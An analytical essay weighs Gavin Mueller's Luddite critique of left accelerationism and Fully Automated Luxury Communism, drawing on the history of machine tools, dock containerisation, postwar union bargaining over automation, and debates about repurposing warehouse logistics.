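# Gavin Mueller's critique of left accelerationism and Fully Automated Luxury Communism

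## What left accelerationists hope automation will do

Left accelerationism is the view that the left should take over and extend the technology capitalism has developed, instead of resisting it. Left accelerationists expect automation, under the right politics, to free people from having to work for a living. Gavin Mueller, a Marxist media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues that they are wrong in *Breaking Things at Work* (Verso, March 2021). Mueller's targets include two earlier Verso books, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams's *Inventing the Future* (2015) and Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). In an interview with Harry Holmes (2021), also titled *Breaking Things at Work*, Mueller said the left had spent a few years in an "accelerationist moment". Mueller's alternative draws on the Luddites, the English weavers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth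 century. *Decelerate Now* (Mueller 2020) describes them as skilled users of technology who fought only the machines that threatened their autonomy.

Both camps can claim Marx, because his writing on machines is hopeful in some places and bleak in others. The hopeful text is the "Fragment on Machines", a few pages of the *Grundrisse*, the notebooks he filled in 1857–58. Marx argues there that capital keeps replacing labour with machinery, so people need less and less time to produce what they live on. Under capitalism this does workers little good, because profit still depends on labour time and firms turn the hours they save into more work for profit. Marx reasons that if workers held the surplus themselves, those hours could become free time for art, science or whatever else they wanted. But Fred Turner (2016) points out in *On Accelerationism* that in the same pages Marx also describes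 machines drawing in workers' living labour and turning people into mere attachments.

The machinery chapter of the first volume of *Capital* (1867) supports Mueller's argument better. In it, Marx shows factory owners using machines to lengthen the working day, speed up work and replace skilled workers with cheaper ones. He remarks that one could write a whole history of the inventions since 1830 made only to arm capital against workers' revolts. But left accelerationists can quote the same chapter, because Marx also writes that workers needed time and experience to learn to attack the way capital uses machines rather than the machines themselves.

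The British critic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" in 2010 to criticise the view that the way out of capitalism is to push it further, however destructive that becomes. The literary scholar Steven Shaviro traces the idea from French philosophy of the 1970s to Nick Land, who in the 1990s looked forward with some glee to finance and technology dissolving humanity. In 2013 Srnicek and Williams tried to reclaim the word for the left in "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics". They rejected Land's faith that speed alone would be enough. Their claim was closer to Marx's, that property relations eventually hold back the productive forces that grew up under them, and they wanted the left to adapt the new technologies to emancipatory ends. *Inventing the Future* expands the manifesto's programme but hardly uses the word "accelerationism". In an endnote that Shaviro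 quotes, they explain that the word had acquired too many rival meanings, but that they still hold its tenets as they understand them. Shaviro found that much the same proposals looked "downright moderate and reasonable" without the word.

### Folk politics and surplus populations

Srnicek and Williams begin with the left's recent defeats. Millions marched against the Iraq War without preventing it, and the gap between rich and poor kept growing after Occupy filled city squares following the 2008 crash. Srnicek and Williams grant that states and corporations repress protest, but doubt that repression is worse now than in the late nineteenth century, when workers made considerable gains. They therefore place part of the blame on the left's habit of "folk politics", the intuition that whatever is immediate is better and more authentic. In practice, that means reacting to the latest outrage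 when the left should be planning for decades, or putting effort into local currencies and ethical shopping without changing the national economy.

The claim about "folk politics" is narrower than the label suggests, and even Shaviro, who finds the argument irrefutable, thinks the label condescending. Srnicek and Williams say that all politics starts locally and that folk politics can keep a hospital open or stop an eviction. But they argue that it can't replace capitalism, because nobody can see the whole global economy from their local position. One response is to shrink politics to a human scale. Srnicek and Williams instead want to expand what people can understand and control, partly through better economic models and new technology. They take a similar line on unions, which on their reading of the record tend to react to new machinery after the fact and make wage concessions that only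 delay its adoption. They want unions to accept automation and bargain for shorter hours in exchange.

They also argue that the old aim of a decent job for everyone has stopped working. By the proletariat they mean everyone who must sell their labour to live, whether or not anyone will hire them. The surplus population is the part of this group that can't find waged work. It grows when peasants lose their land and start to need wages, and the entry of China, India and the post-communist countries into the world labour market left 1.5 billion more people reliant on waged work. It also grows when racism and sexism shut people out of formal jobs, and it can grow when machines raise output per worker.

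Srnicek and Williams argue that technology raises unemployment only under particular conditions. Cash machines cut the number of tellers in each bank branch, but banks responded by opening more branches, and the total number of tellers held steady. Unemployment can rise when demand grows too slowly to absorb the extra output, when the skills required change faster than workers can learn them, or when the technology is so general that even the new industries need few people. Srnicek and Williams think a number of these conditions now hold.

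A large surplus also hurts people who have jobs, since employers can more easily replace them. Srnicek and Williams see the results in stagnant wages, zero-hours contracts and "jobless recoveries", where output recovers after a recession without the return of routine jobs. They expect slums to persist in poorer countries, because factories there are automating before they have employed a large industrial working class. Full employment would require fast growth, but they cite an estimate that new industries employed just 0.5 per cent of American workers. Governments manage the surplus with workfare, border controls and prisons.

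Left accelerationists aim for a post-work society, in which people no longer depend on a job to live. People would still put a great deal of effort into activities such as learning an instrument, but they wouldn't be selling that time to an employer.

### Four demands that need each other

Srnicek and Williams make four demands: full automation, a shorter working week with no cut in pay, a universal basic income and a weaker work ethic. They hope that meeting these demands would break the free-market consensus of recent decades and leave workers strong enough to go further, but they don't claim that it would end capitalism.

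Full automation on its own would be a disaster for people who live on wages, because it cuts the demand for labour. Left accelerationists therefore want a shorter working week, which cuts the supply and spreads the remaining work among more people. They would start with a three-day weekend, which also saves a day's commuting. But free time is worth little to someone who can't pay the rent, so they want a basic income too. It has to go to everybody, and it has to be enough to live on, because a lower one would subsidise employers. It has to come on top of the welfare state, because using it to replace public services would just create new markets.

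The basic income then encourages further automation. People who can afford to refuse a job will refuse the dull and dangerous ones, so employers must raise the pay for that work, and machines that used to cost too much become worth buying. Shorter hours also raise wages, because labour becomes scarcer and workers can bargain harder. This gives firms another reason to automate, and the automation allows hours to be cut again.

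The work ethic seems out of place on the list, since no parliament can legislate it away. Srnicek and Williams include it because the Nixon and Carter administrations both tried and failed to pass a form of basic income in the United States. They blame the failure mainly on beliefs about the work ethic of the poor. Low-paid workers themselves turned against the plan because they feared being seen as welfare recipients. As evidence that the ethic is weaker than it looks, Srnicek and Williams cite a survey in which only 13 per cent of people worldwide found their jobs engaging. Turner doubts that the figure shows this. Gallup ran the survey for chief executives, and Turner reads it as a measure of how well employers draw on their workers' inner lives.

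Left accelerationists demand full automation because it may not happen otherwise. Economists had pointed out that if machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be rising rapidly, but its growth had slowed over the previous decade. Srnicek and Williams reply that firms take five to fifteen years to reorganise around digital technology, and that low wages give them little reason to buy machines. Fewer than one in ten of the American companies that could benefit from industrial robots had installed any. If cheap labour is the obstacle, the market won't remove it on its own. Higher minimum wages would help, as would public investment and research into machines that replace workers instead of assisting them.

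So they treat the estimates current at the time, that machines could do between 47 and 80 per cent of existing jobs, as a yardstick for a political movement and explicitly not as a prediction. They don't expect automation ever to be complete, because some tasks will be too hard to automate and many people believe that humans ought to raise children and look after the sick. They describe two options for care work, valuing it more highly or automating much of it, and don't choose between them.

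This position is stronger than the slogan suggests, because slow productivity growth can't refute a demand. But that protects only part of the argument. The urgency comes from the chapter on surplus populations, which forecasts longer jobless recoveries, bigger slums and too few new jobs over the coming decades. Mueller also denies the demand's assumption that workers would want the machines employers buy to save on wages.

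### Bastani's argument from abundance

Bastani, a co-founder of the left-wing outlet Novara Media, reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about prices. Socialist Standard's *FALC* (2022) quotes the definition of communism in Bastani's book: a society without work or scarcity, in which labour and leisure blend into each other. In *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist* (2020), Bastani writes that the idea "began with Karl Marx". Bastani draws largely on Marx's "Fragment on Machines" and considers it significant that English readers had to wait until 1973 for it. Bastani told The Quietus, in *Red Player One*, that twentieth-century communists were mostly working from other texts.

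The argument starts with information. An album is expensive to record but costs almost nothing to copy. According to Exeposé's interview *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), Bastani thinks information is replacing land and labour as the central factor of production, in a "Third Disruption" on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On this argument, the price of anything that takes the form of information should fall towards zero, as it has for music.

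Bastani relies on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, and expects ever cheaper computing to let machines do more and more of what people now do for wages. The result would be what the book calls "extreme supply" of labour as well as of information (Levy 2019). Bastani told The Quietus that the sun delivers in ninety minutes the energy humanity uses in a year, and solar cells and batteries keep getting cheaper. Cheap energy lowers the cost of everything that takes energy to make. For minerals, Bastani proposes to mine asteroids, using cheap power, robots and the rocket boosters that have been able to land themselves since 2015. A Japanese probe has already brought material back from an asteroid. The last technologies the book covers are gene editing, which is supposed to turn healthcare into an information good, and meat produced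 without animals.

Abundance is a problem for capitalism because a firm has to sell for more than its costs, and it can't do that for long if people can get the same thing for almost nothing. UnHerd quotes the book's line that, under natural abundance, "production for profit begins to malfunction". Firms respond by making things scarce again. Bastani's favourite example, in the Exeposé interview, is the drug industry, where most of the value lies in information and patents keep the price up. Abundance therefore won't arrive by itself. Critics have called Bastani a technological determinist, and the reply is that the book's opening describes where present trends lead if politics doesn't change, possibly to human extinction.

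The later steps of the argument are weaker. Copying a song is nearly free, but a solar panel still takes metal, land and someone to install it, and an asteroid has to be retrieved. Such things can become much cheaper without becoming nearly free. Some of the medical claims are doubtful too. Bastani told The Quietus that Huntington's disease, sickle-cell anaemia and Parkinson's each come from a single wrong letter of DNA, and that with the right funding and patent rules they could be gone in ten years. The genetic description fits sickle-cell, but Huntington's comes from a stretch of DNA that repeats too many times, and most Parkinson's has no single genetic cause. Bastani also said in that interview that energy and labour matter far more than asteroids, and the argument is strongest when limited to those two. If both became very cheap, most other things would become much cheaper, and it would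 be hard to avoid the question of who benefits.

The book's programme is much more modest than its title. Radical Art Review (2019) describes it as a set of immediate steps for an elected Labour government, and Robinson (2019) as a self-consciously populist and anti-globalist platform. Its core is Universal Basic Services, which would give everyone services such as housing, education, transport and healthcare free or very cheaply. In *Could fully automated luxury communism ever work?* (2019), Bastani told Huck that this amounts to radical social democracy in the short term, with the end of wage labour as the goal to keep in mind. Bastani also wants to decarbonise fast, and thinks voters will support this if it promises them a better life, a pitch he calls "luxury populism". He added that decarbonising would also mean more work, which is in tension with his hope of abolishing work.

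Bastani told Exeposé that the three of them, along with the journalist Paul Mason, had all broken with the deep green and anarchist politics of the years before 2008. They differ over what should follow. Srnicek and Williams write of "postcapitalism", and Viewpoint Magazine's *The Future Has Already Happened*, a review in the magazine Mueller helps to edit, complained that they leave private property alone and never settle who will own the machines. Bastani writes of communism, and means by it an end to production for profit. Srnicek and Williams rely on a basic income where Bastani relies on free services. They also give their project decades, most of it spent changing common sense and rebuilding the left's organisations, whereas Bastani was writing for a Labour Party that hoped to take office under Jeremy Corbyn. (Verso did try the quick route for them as well: in November 2015, Viewpoint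 Magazine reports, it sent *Inventing the Future* to every member of Labour's shadow cabinet.)

They also disagree about the obstacles. Bastani thinks abundance is on its way but firms are using patents to restrict it. Srnicek and Williams think low wages discourage automation, so workers will have to force it. It would count against Bastani if patents fell but prices didn't, and against Srnicek and Williams if wages rose and employers bought machines that only made the remaining staff work faster.

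## Mueller's case that machines at work serve control

Mueller made an early version of this argument in *The Rise of the Machines* (Jacobin, 2013), which opens with his summer job at McDonald's. The till worked out the change, a button measured each drink, and nearly every machine had a timer. Other kitchens had required him to learn at least some basics of cooking, but the machines at McDonald's kept what he needed to know to a minimum, which presumably made him easy to replace. According to the essay's subtitle, automation "isn't freeing us from work" but keeping people under capitalist control. The essay appeared in the same year as Srnicek and Williams's manifesto.

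*Breaking Things at Work* builds this into a longer argument that employers choose machines partly to control workers, and not only to raise output. New machinery then breaks up the organisation that workers have built. Union leaders and politicians have promised leisure through automation before, and workers didn't get it. So a left that waits for automation, or demands it, weakens the people who would have to win a post-work society. That conclusion is about strategy, and it could be wrong even if the historical claims behind it, which other historians can check, are right. The reviewer Zachary Loeb, in *Specters of Ludd*, describes the book as less a history than a manifesto, which is a reason to examine how much each case proves.

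Some of the argument comes from Italy. Mueller told Jamie, an editor of the magazine Notes from Below, that Raniero Panzieri had influenced his view of technology. Panzieri was a socialist whose journal *Quaderni Rossi* studied factory work in the early 1960s. He argued that capitalists' need for control shapes which machines engineers develop. He was answering the many Marxists of the time who thought that capitalists misused machines that were rational in themselves. In *The Nights of King Ludd*, the book's first chapter, Mueller also credits Panzieri, Sergio Bologna and Mario Tronti with the idea of class composition. On this view, workers become a class, rather than just a set of people with similar incomes, through the way their work brings them together and through their fights with employers, and new machinery can undo both.

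### Machine tools

Mueller's main evidence that employers buy machines for control is David Noble's history of machine tools. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate the cutting of metal parts. In record-playback, a machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it could then repeat. In numerical control, a programmer wrote out the movements as numbers for the machine to follow. Record-playback still required a skilled machinist to make the recording, while numerical control let a firm move the machinist's knowledge from the shop floor to an office.

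In *Against Automation*, the book's third chapter, Mueller follows Noble in arguing that record-playback was efficient too, and that management neglected it because managers wanted to take control of production away from the machinists. The armed forces drove the development of numerical control, and Noble found that they put performance and exact command ahead of cost. Management's motive is plausible because American workers struck more often in the 1940s than in the Depression, and Ford's plants had strike activity every other day on average.

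But the Air Force, which paid for numerical control, also had a good technical reason to prefer it. It wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, and a record-playback machine can only repeat what somebody has already cut by hand. That doesn't explain why firms that made simpler parts also passed over record-playback. Noble's explanation is more persuasive for those firms, although by then military money had given numerical control a long lead. Noble also found that managers didn't get all the control they wanted, because the new machines still needed skilled people to watch and correct them.

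The chapter's account of Ford is weaker. Mueller says the company's new strategy came soon after a 24-day strike at the River Rouge plant, but that strike took place in May 1949, and Ford had created the first Automation Department in 1947. The strike may help to explain why Ford put automated factories in Cleveland and Buffalo, away from the unrest in Detroit, but it can't explain why the company set up the department.

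Mueller doesn't think employers always need to redesign the work. He takes from an unpublished chapter of *Capital* a distinction between two ways of bringing labour under capital. In "formal subsumption" the capitalist takes the profit while workers such as weavers go on working as before. In "real subsumption" the capitalist rebuilds the work around new machines. Mueller insists that the first doesn't have to lead to the second. If it did, resistance could only delay the change. One of his counterexamples comes from the historian Michelle Perrot, who found that French weavers held off the factories, some of which went bankrupt while people continued to weave at home, though the factory owners eventually won.

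### The docks

A new machine can weaken even the workers who keep their jobs. Mueller gives the example of a factory where people walk between stations, and talk or smoke on the way. An assembly line keeps each worker in one place. He thinks gig work apps do something similar by managing each worker separately.

His longest example is the docks. Before shipping containers, longshoremen moved cargo by hand, piece by piece. The work was dangerous and irregular, and it produced strong loyalties. Stan Weir, who worked on the San Francisco Bay Area docks, remembered colleagues who were poets, artists and teachers. Then shipping companies adopted standard metal boxes that a crane could lift from a ship straight on to a train or truck. The ports needed far fewer workers, and some of the work now required electricians, truck mechanics and crane operators. Other unions claimed some of these jobs.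 Mueller describes how workers who had shared one job and one culture ended up in several trades.

The dockworkers' unions negotiated over these changes and, in Mueller's view, surrendered. On the West Coast, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union gave up work rules, including a 2,100-pound limit on each load hoisted out of a ship. Weir wrote that on the agreement's first day, men in the hold handled loads at least twice as heavy as the day before. Mueller also cites a 92.3 per cent rise in workers' compensation cases on American waterfronts between 1958 and 1967, which he blames on workers' loss of control over the pace and style of their jobs.

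The statistic can't support all of that. Mueller uses it as evidence about accident rates, but it counts cases, which also depend on how much cargo people moved and how readily they filed claims. It also covers the whole country from 1958, whereas the West Coast union signed its agreement in 1960. Weir's testimony is better evidence, but it points to a different cause. Men still handled the heavier loads by hand, so the loss of a work rule hurt them before containers had replaced most of the work. This fits Mueller's view that workers need control over the labour process, but it also means that a union can lose that control without a new machine and might be able to keep it when one is introduced.

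In return, employers guaranteed that registered longshoremen would not be laid off and paid for early retirement. The men who stayed could still hold up an enormous amount of trade, even though there were now few of them. Mueller himself reports that in 2011 members of the same union damaged freight cars and dumped grain during a contract dispute in Washington State.

Even the Marxists Mueller draws on disagreed about whether automation weakens workers. The Johnson-Forest Tendency was a small American group with many members in factories, named after the pseudonyms of C.L.R. James and Raya Dunayevskaya. James thought automation would connect production so closely that only the workers as a whole could control it, and was preparing the way for government by workers' councils. Dunayevskaya expected more from the struggle against the machines. The Italian theory also allows that workers can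 recover. Machinery took away the skills of an older generation in the car factories, but the unskilled "mass workers" who followed found new ways to resist.

So Mueller needs the more modest claim that machinery disrupts workers' organisation without destroying it for good. Workers can reorganise, but that takes time, and employers can change the work again before they've finished. *Decelerate Now* makes roughly this claim, saying that constant reorganisation "scarcely gives workers time to get back on their feet, let alone fight".

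### Reuther's six-hour day

In 1949, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who coined "cybernetics" for the study of self-regulating systems, wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the United Automobile Workers, to warn him about automation. Industrialists had tried to hire Wiener to help automate their factories, and he expected "disastrous" unemployment. He suggested that Reuther could try either to secure the profits from the machines for labour or to suppress the ideas behind them completely, and offered to back him either way. Reuther later invited Wiener to speak at a union conference, but Wiener was ill and declined.

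The car workers' and miners' unions instead agreed to link wage rises to productivity. According to Mueller, this meant accepting whatever machinery the employers brought in. Reuther told car workers to think of the future, when they would have a six-hour day. Dunayevskaya replied that the working day hadn't changed since workers won the eight-hour day through their own struggles. A car worker she quoted said automation had meant "unemployment and overwork" at the same time. Coal miners called one new machine the "man killer", and she wrote that mechanisation had cut the workforce in the mines in half.

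Charles Denby, a Detroit car worker, collected more testimony for *News and Letters*, the workers' newsletter that Dunayevskaya edited. The people he spoke to complained about the pace and the strain, but they also missed working with each other. Before automation, they'd had some say over the speed of the work and could help a colleague. Management had needed their experience to get a new machine running, and Denby remembered that in the first few weeks with one, "we felt like human beings". Mueller concludes from these accounts that workers wanted sociable and creative work, not just more time away from it. This directly challenges left accelerationists, who hope to free people from jobs and pay less attention to making the jobs better.

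Activists gathered this testimony for their own newsletter, so we can't infer from it what most workers thought. Mueller also calls the miners' walkouts of 1949–50 the first strike against automation, although the miners were fighting over their contract and payments into their welfare fund too. Still, Dunayevskaya seems right that people's view of a machine depends on whether they have to operate it. In a recent parallel, Brian Merchant's *Why office workers are turning against AI* (2026) describes an analysis of employees' Glassdoor reviews in which directors and more senior managers wrote about AI most positively. Software engineers were also positive on balance, so the divide isn't simply between managers and everyone else.

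Reuther's broken promise doesn't rule out using automation to shorten the working day. In the early 1950s the union's branch at River Rouge campaigned for thirty hours' work at forty hours' pay, but Reuther opposed the campaign, and the national union put wages and benefits first. Srnicek and Williams can fairly say that this is why they make shorter hours a separate demand.

A closer precedent for their programme is a statement on the "Triple Revolution" that a group of American radicals and intellectuals sent to President Johnson in 1964. They wanted the government to plan and encourage automation, and to fund public works, housing and redistribution so that everyone would benefit. Others proposed parks, gymnasiums and swimming pools, in the belief that people would need more public services to make full use of their new leisure (Elrod, 2018). Mueller says that policymakers did nothing,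 but Johnson appointed a commission, which recommended a minimum income in 1966. Congress never enacted one. The programme failed because its supporters couldn't get it adopted, which should worry anyone who proposes something similar but is little evidence of whether it would have worked.

### From the history to a strategy

Jamie put the case against waiting as a question: why organise at Uber if driverless cars are around the corner? Later in the interview, Mueller brought up the German Social Democrats of the early twentieth century, who believed that history was on their side. He said this belief shaped their strategy and their view of capitalist technology, and that it ended in fascism. But fascism had many other causes, and the comparison doesn't fit his main opponents very well. Srnicek and Williams demand automation because they think it may not happen otherwise, and Bastani doesn't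 think abundance will arrive without politics.

Mueller's argument against demanding automation depends on the order in which employers and workers get what they bargained for. Srnicek and Williams want unions to accept machines in exchange for shorter hours. Postwar unions made a similar deal in exchange for higher pay. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, Mueller said that the link between pay and productivity lasted a fairly short time, while the new technology undercut the unions that had agreed to it. A deal for shorter hours would have the same problem. Once employers had the machines, the union would have to defend the shorter week year after year, perhaps with fewer members and less control over the work.

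Left accelerationists can answer that a basic income would let people refuse bad jobs, so workers would be stronger before most of the machines arrived. Mueller's conclusion wouldn't follow if the basic income came first, but it probably would if employers got the machines first. The West Coast longshoremen did get lasting security for giving up their work rules, which suggests that such a bargain can hold. But they were already unusually well organised, and the deal did nothing for people who would have found work on the docks later.

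Mueller shares more of his opponents' aims than his book suggests. He told Computer Weekly that most people work too much, and that societies are already productive enough to give everyone a decent life with much less work. Unlike "the post-work utopians", he would get there through labour politics, not new technology. His position is coherent, but it relies on the productivity of past machines, including some that workers had good reason to fight. He needs to explain why the left should stop at existing machines, or which new ones it should accept.

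### Slowing down to organise

Mueller calls his alternative decelerationism, which means slowing technological change while workers build organisations that can fight over it. In *Decelerate Now*, he argues for giving people more autonomy at work, judging technology by what it does to the labour process, and rejecting efficiency and higher output as goals in themselves. He wants this politics to spread through collective action. He thinks only struggle can end capitalism, and that neither state reforms nor "the increasing superfluity of goods" will do so, which rules out Bastani's route.

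Mueller distinguishes this from the "slow lifestyle" that some better-off people choose. A consultant who spends weekends offline may feel better, but that doesn't give Amazon warehouse workers longer breaks. Jamie offered a better example, in which cleaners at a British university refused to use a thumb scanner brought in to check when they started and finished work, and made their employer remove it. Mueller called this a small victory, and said it disproved the truism that opposing progress never works.

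Mueller hopes for allies outside the workplace. They include the degrowth movement, which denies that people's well-being depends on endless economic growth; the right-to-repair campaign, which wants people to be able to maintain their own devices, from laptops to farm equipment; and the Maintainers, a research network that studies care and repair instead of innovation. He also counts free software as a Luddite technology. He admits that such projects are in some ways incommensurable, and he doesn't want to give them a common programme. Degrowth is clearly related to a slower pace of work, but the right to repair is less so, since someone could support it and still welcome more automation.

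Mueller also claims that people are "practically unanimous" in wanting to decelerate. He cites a Pew poll in which 85 per cent of Americans favoured restricting automation to dangerous work. But wanting to keep machines out of most jobs isn't quite the same as wanting slower change, and Srnicek and Williams are also keen to automate dangerous jobs. He gives more relevant examples from policy, including Jeremy Corbyn's proposed robot tax, South Korea's cut in tax incentives for robotics, and a French law that bans free shipping on discounted books to protect bookshops from Amazon. He expects such reforms to be an important part of deceleration, but not enough on their own. HOLO's *What Tech Workers Can Learn from Luddite Histories* (2023) quotes his later view that "a few hammers" might be needed, beyond legislation, to break with the future planned by Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk.

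Mueller has continued to work on these questions. His University of Amsterdam profile page, *Dr. G.C. (Gavin) Mueller*, lists a preface to a second edition of the book and an article, "The Uber Ideology", both from 2025. That year he also gave talks on "Contesting AI", "Luddism versus Primitivism" and "Luddite Futures".

Decelerationism has much the same problem that Mueller finds in the demand for automation. A labour movement too weak to get a good bargain over new machines may also be too weak to stop them. Mueller answers that resisting machines is one way workers become organised, as it was for the Luddites. He told Computer Weekly about office workers who use "mouse jigglers" to fool the software that monitors them. When one of them discovers that a colleague has a jiggler too, he said, "that's where things start to happen". That may sometimes be true, but the Luddites had close communities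 and the longshoremen had a union before they took on the machines, and people who work alone at home with a mouse jiggler have neither.

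## Can technology built for profit be turned to other ends?

Employers may well buy machines to control workers, but other people might still be able to use the same machines for something better. Left accelerationists think they could, and they use the word "repurposing" for turning technology designed for profit or control to other social ends. Srnicek and Williams call technology "political but flexible" rather than neutral, meaning that a design favours some uses and hinders others, but people keep finding uses its designers never had in mind. They share Mueller's example of numerical control, which they describe as a way to make workers keep up with a machine while hiding the manager's part in it.

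Srnicek and Williams also admit that some technology cannot be repurposed. The Soviet government adopted capitalist machinery and management methods in the belief that both could serve communism, and workers lost their autonomy again. One of these methods was Taylorism, which splits work into measured tasks and moves knowledge of the job from workers to managers. The historian Erik Baker recounts in Real Life's *Emergency Breaks* that Lenin hoped it would shorten working hours. Srnicek and Williams would reject a technology if its only function is to exploit workers, or if nobody could use it without exploiting them, and this test rules out Taylorism. Most technologies pass because they have several possible uses. For example, a machine that replaces skilled labour lets managers dominate the people who run it, but it also makes jobs easier to share.

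Srnicek and Williams give two historical examples, the Lucas Plan and Cybersyn. In the 1970s, workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British company that mainly made military components, faced redundancy. They listed their skills and equipment and drew up a plan of more than 1,200 pages for 150 other products, including medical devices and heating for social housing. Management resisted and the plan fell short of its goals, though Srnicek and Williams credit it with slowing job losses. In Cybersyn, Salvador Allende's government in Chile tried to link factories in a network that would let them manage themselves within a national plan. The project had access to only one mainframe computer, so it relied mostly on telex machines. When more than 40,000 truck owners went on strike in 1972, the government used the telex network to get supplies around the blockades. A coup ended the project the following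 year.

These examples are encouraging, but neither involves technology designed to control workers. The Lucas workers wanted to change what the company made, using skills they already had, and a telex machine sends whatever message someone types. It's harder to redirect a system built to discipline the people who use it, and Srnicek and Williams describe only one attempt to do so, the Soviet one.

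### Muldoon's objections to Mueller

The political scientist James Muldoon opened a discussion of Mueller's book on Verso's blog. In *Fully Decelerated Carbon-Neutral Luddism*, Muldoon (2021) defends repurposing technology, though he isn't an accelerationist. He agrees that employers bring in new systems to get more out of workers, and writes that a decelerated Luddism "may be preferable" to Bastani's communism. But he worries that people who oppose technology in general will overlook the good it can do.

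Muldoon's main complaint is that Mueller never settles what "technology" means, using the word sometimes for factory equipment or software and sometimes for a whole regime of workplace discipline. Mueller blames technology itself in some passages for reducing workers' autonomy, but elsewhere praises hackers who refit devices for their own purposes. Muldoon concludes that the book's real target is systems of labour management, and that Mueller gives no way to tell harmful uses of technology from beneficial ones. Muldoon points out that new technology has given some workers more autonomy by letting them work from home.

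He is right about the word, but less right that a test is missing. In *Decelerate Now*, Mueller quotes the Luddites' phrase "Machinery hurtful to Commonality" and says that Luddism values workers' freedom to set standards and improve their conditions. That standard is enough to judge many machines, and it fits Muldoon's example, because a laptop at home gives people more control over their time until the employer installs monitoring software on it. Srnicek and Williams's test is hardly better at telling technologies apart. Few technologies do nothing except exploit people, so nearly all of them pass, and the left would still have to decide what to change.

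Muldoon also accuses Mueller of caricature, for letting Bastani's "only half serious" book represent large parts of the left and for making earlier Marxists look like uncaring authoritarians. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of socialism in Germany before the First World War, wanted workers to help govern industry and warned that a communist economy without workplace democracy could become "a basis for despotism". Rosa Luxemburg wanted to reorganise factories to provide healthy workrooms, short hours and more varied work.

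These quotations show that Mueller is unfair about their politics. They are weaker evidence about technology, because Kautsky was mostly discussing who should run the factory. Someone can want workers to elect their managers and still think the machines are neutral. Luxemburg comes closer to Mueller's concern with the labour process. But Kautsky also feared that workers in sole control of a powerful industry might cut output and raise prices at everyone else's expense. Mueller needs an answer to this, because his test covers what a machine does to the people who operate it but largely leaves out the people who depend on what it makes.

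### Free software and Turkopticon

Mueller accepts some new technologies, and free software is his favourite example. Early programmers routinely shared their code. Once companies began to sell software and copyright law was extended to cover it, sharing could be a crime. The programmer Richard Stallman responded with a licence that lets anyone read and change a program, on condition that whatever they build from it carries the same licence. Mueller calls free software a "Luddite technology" because it protects programmers' control over their own labour process. He told Notes from Below that it also improved their bargaining position. Without it, Microsoft and Apple might each have had its own programming language, and anyone who had learned one would have been stuck with that employer.

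Stallman's licence is itself a kind of repurposing, since companies relied on copyright to prevent copying and the licence uses it to guarantee that people can copy. Mueller could reply that the hackers built an alternative instead of waiting to inherit Microsoft's software. But Srnicek and Williams also want people to invent new tools, so they and Mueller differ little on this point.

The example also creates a problem for Mueller. His book quotes a description of Google as a mass of ordinary computers running open-source operating systems, with software on top that nobody outside the company can see. Google has made a Luddite technology part of a business that Mueller considers a model of surveillance. If corporations can do that, a technology's origin doesn't determine what it can be used for.

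Turkopticon is closer to what left accelerationists have in mind. It is a tool for people who do small online tasks for pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where employers hold most of the power and information. Irani and Silberman's *Turkopticon* describes how the tool lets workers publicise and rate their dealings with employers, and a browser extension shows the ratings on Amazon's own pages. Mueller cites it in his Computer Weekly interview as a technology that can support workers' autonomy and help them organise. Amazon still owns the marketplace, however. A later essay by Irani, whose title also begins with *Turkopticon*, follows the project from 2009 to 2024 as it moved from software to organising workers. Mueller would presumably approve of this shift, because he values such tools mainly for the organisation they make possible.

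Baker concludes in Real Life that Mueller is ambivalent about technology, not hostile to it, and notes that other figures in Mueller's history were ambivalent too. William Morris, the Victorian designer and socialist, wanted machines to shorten working hours, and Black radicals of the 1960s and 1970s demanded "people's community control of modern technology". So Mueller concedes that workers can adapt technology built for profit, especially when they do it themselves and on a small scale, but not that a left-wing government could take over a corporation's whole system and run it for the public.

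Mueller's book includes an earlier version of this argument, from *Processed World*, a magazine that San Francisco office workers founded in 1981. One editor, Tom Athanasiou, thought that in a different society computers could match resources to needs and do away with markets. Another, Maxine Holz, wanted readers to remember what computers were doing to workers at the time. Both could be right, since Athanasiou was describing a possible society and Holz the existing one.

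### A retailer's warehouse

Srnicek and Williams call logistics an important "transition technology" between capitalism and what comes after it. Pirani (2021) sums up Mueller's response to building a post-capitalist society on Walmart's logistics as "No way". Baker reads Mueller as saying that a socialist Amazon is a contradiction in terms. Looking at the parts of a warehouse separately makes it easier to judge who is right.

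The stock records are the easiest part to reuse, and nothing in Mueller's argument is a reason to discard them. Software tracks what is on the shelves and predicts what people will order, and a public distributor would need much the same information. Srnicek and Williams want a postcapitalist economy to respond to changes in what people consume, which they think Soviet planning failed to do. Baker goes too far in adding that large firms' logistics disprove the claim that only markets can coordinate production and distribution efficiently, since a retailer still buys and sells at market prices.

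The handheld scanner is a harder case because it directs workers to their next location and records how long they take. Mueller's book describes an Amazon warehouse that fired workers who received more than three automated warnings for slowness. One temporary worker said managers would tell people that "the machine fired you". Both sides would get rid of the timing and the warnings, which are an electronic form of Taylorism.

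Left accelerationists and Mueller might disagree about the directions the software gives workers. Left accelerationists could keep them, because without them workers would have to search a huge building for a phone charger. Mueller could object that if the software puts goods wherever there is space, workers can't find anything without the computer and have lost their knowledge of the job. This objection seems right about a scanner that gives one instruction at a time. But workers who could see the whole list of orders and plan their own routes would be using the computer for information while still directing their own work.

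Srnicek and Williams applaud machines that do the heavy lifting, and moving goods by hand did ruin people's bodies. But a robot that brings shelves to a worker also keeps that worker in one place and sets the pace, much as an assembly line does. A new owner could slow the robots by changing a setting, but making the job less isolated would require rearranging the floor or rotating people between tasks, and both cost money. A public owner under pressure to keep prices low might decide against both.

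Mueller told Computer Weekly that the promise of next-day delivery comes at the expense of warehouse staff who must constantly speed up, and of drivers who don't have time to stop to urinate. Srnicek and Williams are inconsistent about this kind of speed. They observe that just-in-time supply chains, in which firms hold little stock and have goods arrive as they need them, are very effective at breaking unions, but fifteen pages later they say that a postcapitalist economy will need just-in-time logistics.

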